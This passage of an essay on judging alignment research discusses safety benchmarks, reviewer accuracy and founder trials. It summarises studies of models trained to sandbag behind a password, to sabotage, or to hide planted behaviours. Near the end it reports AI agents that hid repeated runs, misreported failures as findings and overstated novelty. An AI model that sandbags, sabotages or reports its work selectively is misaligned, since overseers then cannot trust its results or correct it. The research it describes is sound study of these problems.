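| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. The strong negative correlation for weapons knowledge is unsurprising. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped design a weapon.

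If a project defines success as a higher TruthfulQA score, the team could meet that standard by switching to a larger model. It can avoid this by keeping the model the same and changing only the training method, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular. A low correlation with general capabilities isn't enough to make a benchmark a good measure of success either, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

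The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the second gets 0.09. The Brier score is a common measure of forecasts where lower is better, and it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across the language models in the study, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at only 0.20.

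Hendrycks co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for the x-risk sheet. But it found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track general ability, and this weakens any written question about capabilities externalities.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 ability benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that supposedly tested the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Two teams could therefore both promise to "reduce bias" and pass their tests, but achieve different things.

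*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang et al.) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models. Anyone writing an exam should work out what such a program would score and set the pass mark well above it.

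### Planting a known flaw

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a flaw into a model and checking whether a method finds it, since they already know what the flaw is.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test of this kind. A model is sandbagging when it hides what it can do. One team trained five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Their better results with the password proved that they still had the ability. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

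The rules defined a clear win. The investigators had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each innocent model no more than 50%, and to support every accusation with evidence that the referee could follow. They lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right.

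The failed exam still produced a promising way to remove sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use the method for this purpose. It was unreliable for detection because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

Anthropic passed an easier test in January 2026. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. The auditor's summaries flagged only one saboteur, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The sample is also small, since a procedure that caught only 37% of such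 saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in 20.

Human investigators can't play again once they know the answers, so larger samples are hard to get. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts.

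A project can set a numerical target on a repeatable test like this. An earlier automated auditor in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved one such puzzle 13% of the time, and 42% of the time when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. The target has to allow for the training method used to plant and conceal the flaw, since average success in AuditBench ranged from 22% to 51% depending on the method.

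### Turning a safety case into smaller problems

Planted flaws are suited to testing methods for finding bad behaviour. For methods meant to produce good behaviour in future systems, UK AISI's alignment team starts with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Nobody can yet complete such an argument for very advanced AI, so the team sketches one and looks for the gaps.

Its main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over an answer and honesty is supposed to be the winning strategy. A developer would have to defend four claims, and the table gives one gap in each and a problem that follows from it.

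| Claim | Gap | Problem to work on |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the systems to debate well | A model might avoid trying moves that training would reinforce | Train a model to do this deliberately, then test ways to prevent it |
| The debate rewards correct answers | A dishonest debater can quickly make an argument that would take an honest one far too long to refute | Find debate rules that remove this advantage |
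| Behaviour stays similar after release | Real use differs from training | Keep training the model during use so that it stays honest |
| Being right most of the time is safe enough | The model might choose when to be wrong | Combine many answers so that no single one decides the outcome |

The last claim is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a proof guarantees that a model is right 99.9% of the time, so up to 1,000 answers in a million may be wrong. Most of those errors will probably be harmless if they are random, but a model that can choose its errors could get the 1,000 most important answers wrong.

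Someone working on the second gap can say in advance that success would mean proving that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation. An experimenter can check whether such unanswerable arguments occur in real debates between models. Neither needs to solve the rest of the safety case first. UK AISI thinks the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

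However, closing every gap in the sketch would not make a system safe if the sketch left out a necessary claim. All the work might also be wasted if debate turned out to be the wrong method. One commenter on the agenda doubted that debate would work but still expected solving many of the smaller problems to be useful for other approaches. Funders should probably prefer the problems that would matter even if debate failed.

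### Deciding what would stop the work

A team can also name the result that would make it stop. *Safetywashing* suggests one possible rule. If a benchmark measures a safety property well but its scores rise with general ability, later models will probably improve on it anyway, and researchers may do more good elsewhere. A team planning to work on truthfulness could agree to drop the project if the correlation between its benchmark's scores and general ability exceeded, say, 0.7.

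The rule should also specify how many models to test. Wang and colleagues at first seemed to find a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues had set a stopping threshold for the correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added more models, the correlation fell to 0.23, below the threshold. Two days later they wrote a new plan covering 17 more models, though they ran none of the four agent-safety benchmarks on those models. They disclosed all this and described their analyses as exploratory. Without the written threshold, readers could not have seen that the plan had changed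 after a disappointing result.

People may also disagree about whether a failure should end one project or a whole line of research. In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internal activations did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought this counted heavily against using such tools to find misaligned models. Another replied that it counted against the best current tools rather than the whole approach. A stopping rule can settle this beforehand. If the invented deception detector fails its three-month exam, the team should stop building it, but a funder would need to see several different detectors fail before giving up on the approach.

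A team that fails can always say that it needed more time to adjust its method, so the rule should also limit the time for adjustments. The team could allow itself two weeks for improvements after the first failure and then accept the result.

### Do exams draw researchers to the easy part?

A common objection is that people who need a measurable result will work on whatever is easiest to measure. Some evidence for this comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

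Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables called "max" and "min". An AI investigator then had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped to find planted flaws did not improve its predictions, even after another AI system spent a night tuning how the investigator used them.

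One reason may be that planted flaws are too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. The quirks still varied greatly in how easily interpretability tools could find them. Quirks mixed into a model's original training, which is closer to how real flaws arise, were often harder to find than those added afterwards.

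A funder who had judged interpretability by the usual planted flaws would have been too optimistic. But these results don't show that the tools are useless, because predicting the effect of an edit is different from finding a hidden goal, and Szablewski and colleagues used very small models.

Defenders of exams can reply that harder exams exposed the problem. If the tools' makers had promised only to "improve our understanding of models", nobody could have shown where the tools stopped helping. Dropping exams wouldn't remove the temptation. UK AISI argues that researchers already drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, because it is hard to see which problems matter most. A safety case can counter this by showing which gaps nobody is working on.

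I find no way around part of the objection, though.

The reply works only where somebody can build a harder exam, and a funder can help by paying for one before the old exam becomes too easy. Requiring an exam would exclude work for which nobody can build one yet.

### Which kinds of work can name a test

Researchers can best define success in advance in monitoring and control, because a team of attackers can supply the harmful attempts and researchers can count how often they succeed, without knowing what the model would do if left alone. The result goes out of date as models improve, so researchers should state which models the test applies to and make it easy to repeat. Research on resisting jailbreaks can use attackers in the same way.

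Tools for auditing models can also have numerical targets if they are tested on flaws planted by several methods and on some behaviour that arose naturally. Theorists working from a safety case can name the theorem they hope to prove.

Projects that try to train good values into a model can say in advance what would count as failure, but not what would count as success. The method has failed if the model lies or causes harm in a test, but good behaviour could mean either that the model has good values or that it recognised the test. Anthropic asks what would make a developer comfortable releasing a model that could do extreme harm but generally avoids it in the laboratory, and no existing benchmark score is enough to answer that. Funders should ask these projects what would count as failure, and treat a passed test as a reason to try a harder one.

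Agent foundations researchers mostly can't say at the start what would count as success. UK AISI's list of open problems includes finding a formal definition of honesty, and the team admits that many items are not yet concrete enough to work on. Researchers can't set a pass mark for a definition before they know what it should explain, which is one reason this work is a poor fit for an ARPA-style programme. A funder can still ask researchers to report after a year whether any part of their question has become specific enough to test.

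## How well can anyone judge a research project before it is done?

Funders can stop a failing project by testing its progress, but they have to choose projects before there are any results to test. Studies of health grants and AI research suggest that experts can often spot seriously flawed proposals but do little better than chance at ranking sound ones. Even slight skill at ranking helps when most applicants get nothing, although funders will often learn more from a short experiment than from another page of answers.

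### What a weak judgement is worth

Predictive validity, written *r*, is the correlation between judgements made before a project and how the project turns out. Perfect judgement would give an *r* of 1, and a lottery would give 0. Suppose that the values of proposed projects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and that reviewers' scores do too. A project whose score is one standard deviation above average will then be worth *r*σ more than the average project, so the projects a funder chooses beat the average by:

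gain = *r* × *i* × σ

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the chosen projects' average score lies above the average for all proposals. It depends only on the share of proposals the funder chooses, and is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth.

A funder that funds the top-rated tenth of proposals therefore gains 0.35σ if *r* is 0.2 and 0.70σ if *r* is 0.4. Suppose 100 proposals have an average value of 100 points, with a standard deviation of 50. Ten projects picked by lottery would average 100 points. Ten picked by reviewers would average about 118 if *r* is 0.2 and 135 if *r* is 0.4, while ten picked by perfect judges would average 188. On average, a lottery would pick one of the ten best projects, and reviewers would pick 1.7 of them if *r* is 0.2 and 2.7 if *r* is 0.4.

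Being choosier is a poor substitute for better judgement. If *r* is 0.2, funding the top 1% of applicants instead of the top 10% raises the gain only from 0.35σ to 0.53σ, and the funder needs ten times as many applicants to make the same number of grants. A funder with an *r* of 0.4 would gain slightly more than 0.53σ by funding the top 20%.

The formula also shows that only a limited amount of work on a question set is justified. If better questions raised *r* from 0.20 to 0.25, each of the ten chosen projects in this example would be worth about 4 points more. That gain would justify spending an hour of everyone's time, but not a month.

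A few research projects are worth far more than the rest, so the value of projects probably does not follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the logarithm of a project's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, so that the best 1% of projects produce 37% of all the value. Choosing the tenth judged best would then multiply the average value by 1.9 if judgements correlate with the logarithm at 0.2, and by 3.2 if they correlate at 0.4. Good judgement is worth much more here than under a bell curve, provided it works on extraordinary projects as well as ordinary ones.

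Selection by reviewers can be worse than a lottery if their ability to judge ordinary projects doesn't extend to breakthroughs. Imagine 1,000 proposals, of which ten would lead to breakthroughs worth 100 points each. The others are worth 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A lottery for 100 grants would fund one breakthrough on average and produce about 199 points. If reviewers chose instead, and their scores had a correlation of 0.2 with the value of the ordinary projects, the ordinary projects they funded would be worth 1.35 points on average. But if the breakthroughs look odd on paper and are half as likely to be funded as in the lottery, the total falls to about 184 points.

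### What health grants show

The largest body of evidence on *r* comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists give each application a percentile score, with 0 as the best. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores tended to have more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar records.

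Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations (*r* of about 0.09). If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 0, 17% earned no citations at all.

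The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In the original one, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations, or about 43 fewer than the average of 291. But the standard deviation between grants was 574 citations, so the effect was only 0.08 of a standard deviation. An effect that small is clear across 100,000 grants but is almost no help in choosing between two.

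An *r* of 0.09 understates how well the panels can judge applications, because the calculation leaves out the weak ones they rejected. If scores and outcomes followed bell curves, 0.09 among the best fifth would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications. This estimate is rough because citations are far from a bell curve. The 0.19 figure falls within the range MATS found when it compared trainees' research plans with mentors' ratings.

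Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications, and the agency could then choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities. In their data, grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, so an agency could make a small exception by funding those outright and drawing lots for the remainder. The same approach might suit an alignment funder with many more sound proposals than it can afford, since it would save reviewers a lot of time with little loss of accuracy.

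Citations are a doubtful measure of value, especially in alignment, where a much-cited benchmark may do nothing for safety. The panels might be better or worse at predicting what matters than at predicting what gets cited. An alignment funder would also struggle to measure its own *r*. With 60 finished projects, the margin of error would be about ±0.25, so the funder could not tell an *r* of 0.2 from one of 0.4. Telling them apart would take roughly 160 projects, all with outcomes that people agreed on.

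### Do reviewers mark down novel ideas?

If reviewers dislike unfamiliar ideas, they could reject the best projects even when *r* is decent. Goldstein and Kearney cite a 2016 finding that reviewers are systematically biased against more novel proposals. They add that high-impact ideas tend to be highly novel.

A small bias does the most damage when funding is scarce. Suppose reviewers mark novel proposals down by half a standard deviation, and that these proposals are too rare to affect the cut-off. A funder that accepts half of all proposals would accept 31% of the novel ones. A funder that accepts a tenth would accept fewer than 4%, reducing their chances by almost two-thirds.

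Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point to another way novel ideas can lose out. Agencies usually rank proposals by a simple average of reviewers' ratings, and novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer. This can happen even if no reviewer is prejudiced against novelty, as long as some see the point of an unusual idea and others don't. ARPA-E's managers partly avoided the problem by reading the reviewers' comments and overruling the scores.

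The NIH data provide some evidence against a strong bias. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations overall and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%, so the panels did recognise some exceptional work. But the data cover only funded grants, so we can't tell from them how many exceptional ideas the panels turned down.

### Predicting which AI idea will work

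AI research allows a more direct test, because two methods can often be compared on the same benchmarks. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They removed the results and asked which idea had done better on more of the benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and gave them 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues then built an AI system by training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search for related papers. It was right for 29 of the same 45 pairs.

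These results can be converted to *r* if judgements and values follow bell curves. A judge then picks the better of two projects with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is 56% for an *r* of 0.2 and 63% for an *r* of 0.4. The table converts the main results this way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), which is included in the table, ran a similar test using public leaderboards.

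| Who judged | Pairs of ideas | Correct | Equivalent *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 hard pairs | 48.9% | About 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | The same 45 | 60.0% | 0.31 |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | The same 45 | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| The same system | All 1,585 test pairs | 77.0% | 0.75 |
| The same system | Unpublished projects | 63.6% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 without special training | 869 leaderboard pairs | 61.1% | 0.34 |
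| Small model trained on leaderboards | The same 869 | 77.1% | 0.75 |

The experts' result is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, so even an *r* of 0.4 is barely possible. The pairs also came from a deliberately difficult part of the test. However, the figure for the best experts is too high, because Wen and colleagues used the same answers to pick those experts and to measure their accuracy.

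The experts did not even agree much with one another. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with 75.8% agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. But each vote counts toward its own majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would match their majority 69% of the time.

The trained systems show that past results contain patterns that can predict new ones. GPT-4.1 scored only about 52% before training and 77% afterwards. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished projects, which are the fairest check because no model could have seen their results. The leaderboard test was easier in one respect, because Mule and colleagues left out pairs of ideas with nearly equal scores, whereas a funder usually has to choose between proposals that look about equally good. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are several generations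 old, and newer models may well predict better.

An alignment funder could not simply copy this method, because it requires thousands of finished projects with clear winners, and the winner on a benchmark may not make AI systems safer. But a trained model could already help with narrower decisions, such as which of five jailbreak defences to try first.

### How ratings change once the work is done

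Experts might do better with more time and a full proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having researchers carry out 43 proposals for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team assigned the proposals at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each proposal and wrote a short paper, which reviewers rated without knowing who had proposed the idea.

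| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, before the work | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Overall, after the work | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Expected effectiveness, before | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Actual effectiveness, after | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Reviewers had preferred the AI ideas and rated them as more novel, so in this case apparent novelty did not count against a proposal. Once people had carried out the ideas, that preference disappeared and the human ideas ended up slightly ahead, though the difference could be chance.

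The overall ratings before and after the work correlated at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Both figures are close to zero, but the samples are small and the true correlation for human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study can't show that early ratings are worthless. But it does show that one group of proposals can look better than another before the work is done and turn out no better.

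Asking for an itemised budget and a source for each dataset would probably have exposed some of the problems. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six planned to recruit people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Dropping those six projects did not change the main result. Many later criticisms concerned weak improvements over simpler methods, which no question could have revealed. Before the work began, one reviewer wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out".

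### Does scoring each criterion separately help?

Many funders ask reviewers to mark criteria such as merit and feasibility separately, in the hope that several scores will be more accurate than one impression. Whether this works depends on how different the scores are. If *k* scores each have a predictive validity of *r* and correlate with one another at *c*, their average has a validity of:

*r*√*k* ÷ √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

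The table assumes an *r* of 0.2 for each score.

| Scores averaged | Scores that differ a lot (*c* = 0.2) | Scores that nearly agree (*c* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

A reviewer who likes a proposal tends to give it high scores on every criterion, as MATS mentors did when rating trainees, so one reviewer's scores on five criteria are hardly more informative than a single score. A funder would learn more by asking different people to score different criteria before they hear each other's views.

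The same formula applies to adding reviewers, which helps if their mistakes are independent but not if they all make the same one. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts often favoured the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost. Five reviewers who share that bias can produce a clear majority for the wrong idea.

There is little direct evidence that scoring a project on separate criteria first makes the final verdict more accurate. Si and colleagues collected separate ratings for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and none of them clearly predicted the rating on the same criterion after the work was done. But the study had no comparison group that gave only an overall score, so the separate ratings may still have made the overall verdict a little more accurate.

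Experiments with AI judges are mildly discouraging, because the judges were less accurate when they explained their choices. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, it was about 48% accurate, compared with 77% when they trained it on the outcomes alone. Mule and colleagues got better results by rewarding correct predictions, and their training examples included reasoning that assessed each idea against a set of criteria. But the models that explained themselves still reached only 71%, compared with 77% for those that just answered. This may not be true of people.

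A proper test would be simple to design but slow to run. A funder could give the same proposals to two groups of reviewers, have only one group score them against the criteria before reaching a verdict, and compare both groups' verdicts with the projects' results several years later.

### When a day's pilot beats a questionnaire

Unlike most grant reviewers, a research team choosing its next project can try an idea before committing to it. Suppose a team has ten ideas that would each take six months, or 120 working days. Measure value in ordinary days of research, so that an average project is worth 120 days, and assume a standard deviation of half that, or 60 days. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so *i* is 1.54.

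A questionnaire takes a quarter of a day per idea to fill in and has an *r* of 0.2, which is roughly in line with the evidence from grants. A pilot experiment takes a full day per idea, and its *r* of 0.4 is a guess.

| Method | Time spent | Gain from a better choice | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for all ten | 2.5 days | 18 days | 16 days |
| Pilot for all ten | 10 days | 37 days | 27 days |
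| Questionnaire for all, then pilots for the best four | 6.5 days | 35 days | 28 days |

Pilots are the better choice even though they take four times as long, because ten days is short compared with six months spent on the wrong project. They would still be better if their *r* were only 0.3. Combining the two methods does about as well as piloting every idea and takes less time, so it is attractive when there are many more than ten ideas.

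If the standard deviation is always half the project's length, pilots beat the questionnaire only for projects longer than about ten weeks. For a two-week project, neither method improves the choice enough to justify the time spent on all ten ideas, and the team would do better to pick one that looks reasonable and start.

This supports Ethan Perez's habit of running a quick experiment before debating an idea at length, but only when a day's work can reveal something. A day is too short to test a new definition of agency, or a safety method that matters only for models more capable than today's. In those cases the pilot's *r* may be close to zero, and the day would be better spent talking to a sceptical expert.

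A pilot still can't show who would use the result or who else is working on it, so the team should keep asking those questions and spend less time on written arguments about why the method ought to work.

### Cheap experiments that still need checking

AI agents can now run many small experiments with little human effort, which should make pilots even more worthwhile. Suppose agents run pilots for 40 ideas instead of ten, and a researcher takes a quarter of a day to check each one. The highest of 40 scores is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the pilots' *r* is still 0.4, the gain is 52 days. Subtracting the ten days of checking leaves a net gain of 42 days, compared with 27 for ten pilots done by hand.

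But if the agents' mistakes reduce *r* to 0.2, the net gain falls to 16 days, no better than using the questionnaire on ten ideas. Under these assumptions, running 40 pilots with agents beats running ten by hand only if the agents' pilots have an *r* of at least almost 0.3.

Recent tests by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, suggest that this danger is real. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's own work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A team that trusted that pilot might have spent months studying a weakness the models did not have.

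Agents can also make a useless idea look good by repeating an experiment. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which let random variation inflate their results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also made their methods sound more novel than they were, which is a good reason not to let a model rank proposals that include its own.

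The selection formula predicts that the best of ten runs of a worthless method will, on average, score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean run through luck alone. If an agent reports only its best run, the pilot's result may therefore reflect how many times the agent tried rather than how well the method works.

Newer models still need checking. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real work tasks, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

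Quick experiments therefore make some of the Heilmeier Catechism's questions less useful and others more useful. If an agent can try an idea overnight, a team need not argue for long about whether it will work. The team still needs to write down the test for success beforehand, including the method to beat, the number of runs and a rule that the agent must report every run. Someone also has to decide which of the 40 successes would matter, because more pilots will not settle that.

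## Do people who must answer fixed questions run better projects?

Reviewers may be poor at ranking sound proposals, but fixed questions could still help the people who do the work notice sooner that a project is failing. The best evidence comes from trials with start-up founders. Founders taught to state why their idea should work and then test that reasoning dropped more ideas and earned more on average than founders with ordinary business training. The drug company AstraZeneca reports a much larger improvement after adopting five standard questions, but it had no comparison group. The NIH changed its review criteria in 2025 and has so far shown only that its reviewers now score differently.

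### Founders who learned to test their ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo, a management researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, and three colleagues published the first trial in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two groups and gave both groups ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. Founders in the control group followed their own intuitions about how to assess their idea, while the others learned to predict how it would perform and to test their predictions rigorously.

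Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three later ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. In every trial, both groups learned the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and a one-page chart of the main parts of a business, but only the treated group learned to use the tools in a fixed order. Each instructor taught both kinds of class, so a gifted teacher could not give one group an advantage.

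Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, illustrate the method with a founder who plans an online platform for laundries in Milan:

- *Theory.* Laundries close before busy professionals finish work, so families in which both partners have careers would pay more for longer hours.
- *Hypothesis.* At least half of these families would like a laundry service with longer hours.
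- *Test.* The founder surveys a representative sample of customers in the right parts of the city.
- *Decision.* The founder compares the result with the 50% written down beforehand, then keeps, revises or drops that part of the theory.

The survey might show that customers want longer hours but prefer home delivery to a collection centre. The founder could then change one part of the plan and keep the rest.

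These steps resemble the two parts of the Heilmeier Catechism that alignment funders most often leave out: why a new approach should succeed and how its success will be tested.

### What the training changed

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. They recorded a change of direction when a firm made a major change to what it offered or to whom. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published p-values.

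| Outcome | Effect of the training | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project | +9.8 percentage points | +4 to +16 |
| Changed direction exactly once | +8.3 points | +3 to +14 |
| Changed direction more than twice | −3.7 points | −6 to −1.5 |
| Total revenue | +€7,000 | +€700 to +€13,300 |

About a third of the firms ended their projects during the trials. Among these, the trained founders stopped 2.7 weeks earlier on average than the rest. The share of projects ended was 10 to 16 percentage points higher among trained founders in each of the three later trials. In the first trial it was 3.5 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

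Among all 759 firms, the training had no clear effect on the total number of changes in direction. More trained founders changed direction once, and fewer did so repeatedly. The first trial was also misleading here, because its trained founders made more changes overall, which suggested that the method encourages people to change course. An alignment programme that trains 100 people and compares them with a control group could easily make the same kind of mistake.

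The revenue result is the least certain because a few firms could account for much of the difference. The average firm earned about €15,800, but many earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. Innovation Growth Lab, which publishes summaries of such experiments, reports that in one trial by members of the same group, trained firms had higher average revenue but were no more likely to start earning revenue. The gain therefore seems to come from a few firms doing much better.

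Camuffo and colleagues attribute the results to two effects of the training. The first, "methodic doubt", makes founders more aware of what could go wrong, so they demand a higher chance of success before they commit. Suppose a founder thinks an idea has a 40% chance and would pursue anything above 30%. If the training raises that threshold to 50%, the founder will drop the idea, then switch to another if its chance seems likely to exceed 50%, and otherwise give up.

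The other effect, "efficient search", comes from having a theory of what makes an idea valuable, which helps founders rank their ideas and try the best ones first. Once the best two have failed, the rest look unpromising, so they stop instead of trying a fifth or sixth. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but Camuffo and colleagues worked it out after seeing the results, and they call for a more direct test.

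### Did the founders drop the right ideas?

Giving up more often is an improvement only if the abandoned ideas were bad. Innovation Growth Lab's *“Confused” or “unimaginative”?* describes two mistakes that the method should reduce. "Confused" founders pursue worthless ideas, and "unimaginative" founders miss valuable ones. If the training only made people more critical, they would make the first mistake less often but the second more often.

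Coali and colleagues investigated this by following 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial for about five years.

| Outcome | Trained founders | Control founders |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the project within 66 weeks | 45.3% | 31.8% |
| Ended it by 2023 | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Launched it as a business by 2023 | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| New projects started since, on average | 0.81 | 0.48 |

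Most projects in both groups failed, and the training seems mainly to have made them fail sooner. Trained founders lowered their estimates of their project's value within the first eight weeks, while control founders hardly changed theirs in that time and lowered them only later.

The trained group ended up with 36 businesses, compared with 24 in the control group. If the training had made people too critical, the trained group should have had fewer. Chance could explain the difference, since the likely range for the effect runs from 2 percentage points fewer to 14 more, but that range makes a large loss of good ideas unlikely.

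The evidence on the dropped projects is weaker. Two consultants from an Italian start-up incubator rated the founders' original pitches without knowing who had received which training. The projects that trained founders abandoned scored no higher than those the control founders abandoned. But projects that later attracted outside funding averaged 40 out of 100 on the same ratings and the others averaged 37, a difference that could be due to chance, so the raters might not have noticed if trained founders were discarding better ideas. Coali and colleagues also point out that very few abandoned projects in either group had attracted outside funding. That works out to one project in each group, but a project that ends early has little time to raise money.

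It is also unclear whether training made the surviving projects earn more. Among projects still active after 66 weeks, those with trained founders had earned about €3,900 more on average. But nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have earned, and depending on the assumptions made about them, the effect of training could be anywhere from −€3,700 to +€13,600. Among the few businesses that reported revenue for 2022, those with trained founders had a higher mean (€720,000 against €415,000) but a lower median (€57,000 against €100,000).

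The figures on new projects also need caution, because only 67% of the control group answered the final phone survey, compared with 81% of trained founders. Coali and colleagues disclose that they replaced the complicated statistical model in their registered plan with simpler comparisons. The same small group of researchers ran all four trials and the follow-up, so a trial by outsiders would be very useful.

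### From start-ups to alignment teams

These trials are the strongest evidence that this kind of discipline changes how people run projects. It may change alignment projects less, because the founders were learning to think like scientists, and most alignment researchers have had some scientific training and may have less to learn.

However, scientific training mostly teaches people to test whether a finding is true, not whether a project is worth doing. A founder's theory covers who will want the product and what they will pay. In the invented deception detector project, the equivalent is whether any developer would install the detector. The method would probably help most with assumptions like this.

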